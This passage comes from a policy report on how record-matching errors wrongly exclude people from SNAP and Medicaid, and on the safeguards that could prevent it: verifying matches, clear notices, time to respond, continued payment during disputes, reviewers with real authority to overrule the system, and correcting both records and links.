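Supporters of tighter controls worry about the opposite error, paying people who aren't eligible. In *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Boccia and Turman (2026) argue that Congress shouldn't let states with high error rates keep charging federal taxpayers for improper benefits. A limit on wrongful exclusion could make those improper payments harder to stop.

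In the car search, even the matcher that uses full birth dates misses about 9,000 of the 20,000 car owners. SNAP paid $95.8 billion to 42.4 million people in 2025, or about $2,260 each. If each missed car owner received that amount, the total cost would be about $20 million a year.

Loosening the threshold would be a poor way to recover that money. If the agency used the original four fields but also accepted pairs that differed only in locality, it would find about 2,900 more car owners. It would also link about 28,000 more eligible claimants to strangers' cars, so most of the apparent savings would come from denying aid to people entitled to it.

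The $10.1 billion in SNAP payment errors is also a poor measure of the fraud that stricter matching could stop. It includes underpayments, and Bergh and Rosenbaum report that most overpayments go to households that are eligible but receive the wrong amount. State agencies were responsible for more than half of the overpaid dollars in 2023. A limit on wrongful denials wouldn't prevent a state from correcting these errors.

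The fiscal objection does show that an error budget should also limit wrongful inclusion. For example, the agency could require its system to find at least half of the car owners while meeting the other limits. The version that uses full birth dates would meet this requirement.

Some matchers can't meet both requirements at any threshold. When Robach and colleagues raised fastLink's threshold as far as they could on the Italian data, the estimated share of false links fell only from 75% to 65%. An agency with results like these would need better identifying data before it used the links to stop anyone's benefit.

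## What checks, notice and appeals should come before a benefit stops?

An error budget limits how many people a system may wrongly exclude, but a caseworker can't use it to decide what to do about a particular flag. The table lists six safeguards, roughly in the order an agency would use them.

| Safeguard | What it catches | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Independent verification | False matches, and source records that are wrong or out of date | The official only rereads the records the software compared |
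| Notice that names the linked record | False matches that the claimant can recognise at once | The letter goes astray or doesn't say what the system found |
| Time to reply | Errors that a claimant needs documents to disprove | The deadline passes before the documents arrive |
| Payment during the dispute | No errors, but it prevents hardship while the agency investigates | The claimant is a new applicant with no payment to continue |
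| A reviewer who can overrule the system | Wrong conclusions from accurate records | The reviewer has no new evidence or no real authority |
| Correction of the record and the link | Errors that would otherwise come back | Copies of the error survive in other databases |

### Verifying the match

In the United States, the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 applies when an agency checks eligibility for a federal benefit by matching records and at least one of the databases belongs to a federal agency. Before refusing, suspending, cutting or ending the benefit because of a match, the agency must independently verify the information, send the person a notice of its findings and allow time to contest them. If the match concerns income or an asset, the agency must confirm the amount, whether the person actually had the use of it, and when.

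Similar rules would have caught several of the errors described in earlier sections. An official who had to confirm that Syed Ali had the use of a car would probably have discovered that he didn't. An official who had to confirm when an Australian casual worker earned his wages couldn't have relied on an annual average.

The Act lets each agency's Data Integrity Board, a committee of senior officials that approves its matching programmes, waive verification in some cases. The information must only identify a person and give the amount of a benefit that another agency paid, and there must be high confidence that it is accurate. But an accurate benefit record can still belong to someone else, so the board should also check how reliably records are linked to the right person.

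SNAP's National Accuracy Clearinghouse, a new check for people claiming food aid in two states at the same time, must follow the Act. USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2022), the rule that set it up, treats two records as a match only if the name, birth date and Social Security number all agree. A pilot in five southern states found that matches on all three were valid with virtually no exceptions, while matches on the number alone were often due to data entry errors.

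States convert the three details into a code before sending them, and the clearinghouse compares the codes. Changing one letter normally changes this kind of code completely, so records that spell a person's name differently may not match. In a search for duplicates, a missed match lets a double claim through but doesn't exclude anyone.

Strict matching is especially important here because double claims are rare. Before the pilot, only 0.09% to 0.17% of participants in each state were also receiving benefits in another pilot state. If 0.13% of people claimed twice and a looser rule wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the rest, about 43% of its flags would be wrong.

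Someone can be correctly linked to a record in another state and still be entitled to food aid. A woman may have moved and told her old state, whose staff then failed to close her case. In the pilot, 47% of duplicate claims involved people in households where at least one other member was not claiming twice, which suggests that many had moved from one household to another. USDA therefore gives a state 10 days to start resolving a match and to contact the other state. If the other state doesn't respond in time, the first must continue with the application and pay the applicant if she meets the other requirements, so that she doesn't lose a month's food because one agency is slow.

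When software finds no proof that a person is eligible, verifying that result means looking again for a record it may have missed. Staff can try another spelling, search by employer or phone the employer. Rereading the "no record found" message wouldn't reveal a missed match.

### What the notice should name

Bismillah Bee could disprove her link to a stranger's car only after she learned the car's registration number. A useful notice would therefore name the database, describe the linked record and list the details that matched. If the agency was looking for proof of work, the notice should also list the databases the agency searched and the name and birth date it used.

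US rules specify some of what a notice must include. Under USDA guidance on matches with prison and death records, the notice must state the findings, the right to contest them and the deadline. Under the clearinghouse rule, it must also explain what information the household needs to provide and what could happen if it doesn't reply. Federal regulations require SNAP notices of adverse action to mention free legal representation if it is available.

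Identifying the linked record in a notice can endanger someone else or expose their private information. If a woman has fled an abusive husband, a notice sent to him about her new claim could reveal which state she is in. The clearinghouse rule therefore forbids states to reveal the location of people at risk, in letters or over the phone. In other cases, an agency could protect a stranger's privacy by showing only part of an address or registration number, which would usually be enough for the claimant to say that the record isn't theirs.

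States don't have to send a notice if they verify that a prison or death match is wrong and take no action. This saves letters, but the claimant may never learn that her record resembles a prisoner's. Telling her would be worthwhile if the same match is likely to recur.

New Zealand requires agencies to give people written notice of a discrepancy and the action they propose before they act on a match. Its Privacy Commissioner assesses the matching programmes every year and reviews the laws behind them every five years. The Commissioner's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) covers 42 active programmes, six of which broke the matching rules. Through those six, the Ministry of Social Development exchanges benefit data with Canada, Denmark, Greece, Ireland, Jersey and Guernsey, and the United Kingdom. The ministry had not confirmed that it had fixed a problem with the letters that explain how a match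 might change someone's entitlement.

The Privacy Commissioner classed these as minor technical issues and noted that, in the Canadian programme, the ministry did send letters about actual changes. A claimant might think the problem more serious, because the missing letter seems to be the one that would arrive in time for them to object. The assessment does not report how many people challenged a notice or how many challenges succeeded, so we can tell whether agencies followed the procedure but not how many wrongful exclusions it prevented.

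### How long to wait, and whether to keep paying

The 1988 Act gives people 30 days to respond unless a programme has its own deadline. SNAP's can be as short as 10 days. That may be enough for someone who only has to say that she has never lived in Georgia, but it is very little time for someone who needs a letter from a former landlord, particularly if the notice spends several days in the post. In the UK, HMRC now allows a month.

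Whether payments continue during that time matters as much as the deadline. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case brought by New York welfare recipients, the US Supreme Court held that the government must offer a hearing before it ends welfare payments. Recipients must receive the reasons in advance and have a chance to appear, question witnesses against them and present their case to an impartial decision-maker. The court's main concern was that an eligible person could be left with nothing to live on while waiting for a later hearing.

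Justice Hugo Black objected that if stopping payments became slow and expensive, governments would investigate applicants for much longer before paying them. This is a reasonable concern, because the ruling protects people who already receive a benefit and does little for those still waiting, such as Maher Bee, who never had a ration card. Protecting applicants requires a deadline for the agency, such as the one in the clearinghouse rule.

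Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the court allowed the government to stop disability benefits without a prior hearing. It weighed the claimant's interest, the risk of error, how far another safeguard would reduce that risk, and the cost to the government. Disability benefits didn't depend on financial need, and the court considered medical reports relatively reliable evidence. Stopping food aid because of a doubtful match is closer to *Goldberg*, because the recipients are poor and can often answer the disputed question themselves.

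An agency can also use the cost rule from the section on thresholds to decide when to keep paying. Suppose it flags ten people on food aid as ineligible, and nine of the flags are right. At SNAP's average of about $188 a month, paying all ten for another month costs about $1,700 in benefits for ineligible people and protects one eligible person. If a month of wrongful exclusion does 20 times as much harm as a month of wrongful payment, the agency should keep paying unless it is more than 95% sure that the flag is right. Good verification can help it reach that level of confidence and stop sooner.

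SNAP households that request a hearing in time can generally keep their benefits until the decision, but must repay them if they lose. This lets the agency recover some of the money and reduces the cost to taxpayers, though the risk of debt may discourage some eligible people from appealing.

### A reviewer who can overrule the system

Human review protects claimants only if the official has evidence that the software lacked and the authority to act on it. HMRC's staff made every suspension decision in 2025, but without payroll records they had little basis for rejecting a flag. Telangana's officials had to give reasons and evidence only when they disagreed with the software, which gave them an incentive to agree. Requiring reasons for either decision would remove that incentive. Andhra Pradesh's manual override worked better partly because local officials could confirm who a person was without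 the machine.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. National law can authorise such decisions if it provides suitable safeguards. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can count as an automated decision if another organisation relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a match score might count if officials nearly always follow it. But a process like HMRC's, in which staff made the decision with too little evidence, might fall outside Article 22.

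*Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights* (Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken, 2021) describes a slightly different right in a 2018 protocol to the Council of Europe's data protection convention. People should have their views considered before a solely automated decision significantly affects them, unless a law with suitable safeguards makes an exception. This may help a wrongly linked claimant more than human review alone, because a reviewer with the same two records could repeat the software's mistake, whereas the claimant would know, for example, whether she owns a car.

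The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. Staff must be able to disregard or reverse a system's output, and must know that people tend to trust such output too much. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers have postponed them to 2 December 2027.

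Many record-linkage systems may not be subject to these rules. The Act doesn't cover software that only follows rules written by people, so exact-rule matching probably falls outside it. The Act also exempts systems that perform narrow procedural tasks from the high-risk class, unless they profile people. Its preamble gives detecting duplicates among a large number of applications as an example of such a task. This is a poor example for welfare, because a false match can cause an applicant to lose her benefit.

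### Correcting the record and the link

Article 5 of the GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. This duty should cover the links between records as well as the records themselves. A profile that lists somebody else's car as a claimant's is inaccurate even if the vehicle register and the claimant's benefit record are both correct.

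If the agency restores a wrongly stopped benefit but changes nothing else, the software will compare the same records and flag the same person again. The agency needs to store the finding that the two records belong to different people, and the software has to apply it in every later search. If the source record is wrong, the agency that owns it must correct it and tell everyone who received a copy. Otherwise the error can remain in other databases, as it did in Haryana, where Ram Chander and his wife were listed as alive in one government database and still as dead in another.

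The Medicaid death checks that start in January 2027 could cause the same problem. If a state restores a living woman's cover but the Death Master File still lists her as dead, she could lose it again at the next quarterly check. If the Social Security Administration corrected its record, she would be protected everywhere, but that may take time. Until then, her state could record that it has confirmed she is alive and avoid removing her again because of the same false entry.

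### Why appeals can't repair a bad threshold

Suppose an agency wrongly excludes *W* people, a share *a* of them appeal, and a share *s* of those appeals succeed. The number who remain excluded is

*W*(1 − *a* × *s*).

If a quarter of wrongly excluded people appeal and 80% of those appeals succeed, only 20% of those wrongly excluded get their benefits back (0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2). The other 80% remain excluded, even though the appeals body decides most of its cases correctly.

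Few sources measure how many wrongly excluded people appeal, but a quarter is plausible. When India's Supreme Court ordered field checks in Telangana, about 26% of the households whose cards the state had deleted applied for a check. In Robodebt's 2015 pilot, 40% of people contacted the agency after the first letter. Both figures include people who weren't entitled to the money and had less reason to respond, so the share among eligible people may be higher. But contacting an agency is easier than bringing a formal appeal, so fewer people may appeal than these figures suggest.

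Appeal success rates can also be misleading. In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the parties gave the court reversal rates ranging from 3.3% of all decisions to 58.6% of appealed decisions. The higher rate overstates how often the agency was wrong if people with good cases are more likely to appeal. The lower rate understates it because it counts all unappealed decisions as correct.

The next table applies the formula to the earlier search for car owners among a million claimants, again with a quarter of people appealing and 80% of appeals succeeding.

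| Rule for linking a claimant to a car owner | Wrongly excluded | Still excluded after appeals |
|---|---|---|
| All four fields must agree | 1,470 | 1,180 |
| Locality may differ | 29,500 | 23,600 |

The looser rule with appeals leaves 16 times as many people wrongly excluded as the stricter rule without appeals. If the agency counted only successful appeals as errors, it would report 5,900 wrongful exclusions instead of 29,500.

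Even under the stricter rule, appeals alone couldn't bring wrongful exclusions from false matches down to the proposed limit of 245. If all 1,470 people appealed and 80% succeeded, 294 would still be excluded. Verification that catches 80% of the false links before the agency stops benefits would also leave 294. If a quarter of them then appealed and 80% of those appeals succeeded, about 235 people would remain excluded, just within the limit. Verification prevents most of these exclusions because it doesn't depend on the claimant knowing about the error, understanding the procedure or having time to appeal.

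Appeals also take time, and a family that wins after four months has gone those four months without the benefit. Appeals are still needed for errors that verification misses, and a cluster of successful ones can be a sign that something is wrong. But an agency shouldn't rely on appeals to learn how many people it has excluded. Muralidharan and colleagues recommend measuring recipients' experiences in real time, so governments can find and fix exclusion quickly. An agency could do this by phoning a random sample of the people it has flagged each week, including those who never replied.

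### Medicaid and the search for proof

The new Medicaid work requirement shows how a data search can protect claimants. It applies to adults who qualify through the Affordable Care Act's Medicaid expansion. This group had about 20 million enrollees in 2025, according to the implementing rule, CMS's *Medicaid Program Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026). Families USA's *Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements* (2026) gives the income limit for a single person as $22,025 in most participating states.

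States first search the available data for proof of compliance or an exemption. They send a notice only if they find none, and the person then has 30 days to reply. The notice must explain how to show compliance or an exemption, and how to reapply after losing cover. If the search misses a matching record, the person therefore gets a notice, and loses cover only if the notice process also fails to establish compliance or an exemption.

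Suppose 100,000 people meet the requirement or are exempt, and 20% of those who receive a notice don't manage to prove it in time.

| Share whom the data search confirms | People who receive a notice | People who wrongly lose cover |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (the state asks everyone) | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| 70% | 30,000 | 6,000 |
| 85% | 15,000 | 3,000 |

Better matching can confirm a larger share of people, but only those who appear in the data. A gardener whose customers pay in cash may have no payroll record. Exemptions can be missed for the same reason. Nebraska, which became the first state to begin on 1 May 2026, drew up a nearly 300-page index of diagnosis and procedure codes to help identify people who are exempt for medical reasons, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Someone too ill to work who hasn't seen a doctor recently may have none of those codes on file.

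More frequent checks can wrongly cut off more people. States must check compliance at application and renewal, and CMS lets them check more often. In the 70% example, 6% of compliant or exempt people lose cover at each check. With four independent checks a year, about 22% would lose it at least once. The real figure would probably be lower because the same people would tend to fail each time, but those people could lose cover repeatedly.

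In November 2026, CMS offered states more time before they had to enforce Medicaid work requirements. *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements for six months* (Landi, 2026) reports that states can test and improve their systems until 30 June 2027 without denying or ending anyone's cover for noncompliance. Galewitz reports that states had until 11 December to choose between this delay and full enforcement from 1 January.

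States that take the extra time could use it to measure their missed matches, because simply waiting six months would only postpone the errors. They could run the data search, record whom they would have removed, and contact a random sample of those people and their employers. If many turned out to be working or exempt, the state could fix the search before anyone lost cover.

The number of people affected could be large. Mondaq's *CMS Issues Interim Final Rule Imposing Medicaid Work Requirements for Expansion Populations* cites a CMS projection, made before the delay, that enrolment would fall by about 2.3 million in fiscal year 2027. It also cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that the requirement will leave 5.3 million more people uninsured by 2034. Both figures include people who don't meet the requirement, so neither measures wrongful exclusion.

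State agencies are spending millions of dollars on eligibility systems and verification tools, according to Governing's *Medicaid Work Requirements Are Becoming an IT Challenge for States* (2026). When these tools confirm that someone is working, they can spare that person paperwork, but a state that also uses them to look for excess income should verify any match before stopping a benefit.

### What the checks cost

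USDA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that, once all 53 state agencies have joined the clearinghouse, they will run about 66 million searches a year and find about 45,000 matches that need action. It estimates that staff will spend about one minute on each search, six minutes verifying each match and three minutes sending a notice. At those rates, searches will take about 1.1 million hours a year and verification about 4,500. Automating the searches would therefore save far more staff time than skipping verification.

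If an hour of staff time costs $50, verifying a match and sending a notice costs $7.50, or about 4% of the average monthly food aid for one person. Even if we count only the value of the food aid, the two steps pay for themselves if they prevent one person in 25 from wrongly losing a month's benefit.

Six minutes may be optimistic, since officials in another state might not answer the phone. If verification took an hour, the total cost would be $52.50 per match. A wrongful exclusion lasting six months would cost the claimant about $1,130, so the checks would still be worthwhile if they prevented one such exclusion for every 21 matches. USDA also estimates that a household needs five minutes to answer a notice, which seems too low for anyone who has to find a lease or utility bill.

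A home visit costs much more than a phone call, so agencies should reserve visits for cases they can't settle with other evidence. Correcting a wrong link is cheap by comparison, and it saves agencies from paying to investigate the same false match again.

The 1988 Act generally bars a Data Integrity Board from approving a matching programme unless a cost-benefit analysis shows that the programme is likely to be cost-effective. Boards can waive this requirement, and it doesn't apply to the first approval of a match that Congress has ordered. Agencies that carry out the analysis should count a payment withheld from an eligible person as a cost. Otherwise, verification will appear to reduce the programme's savings every time it prevents a wrongful exclusion.
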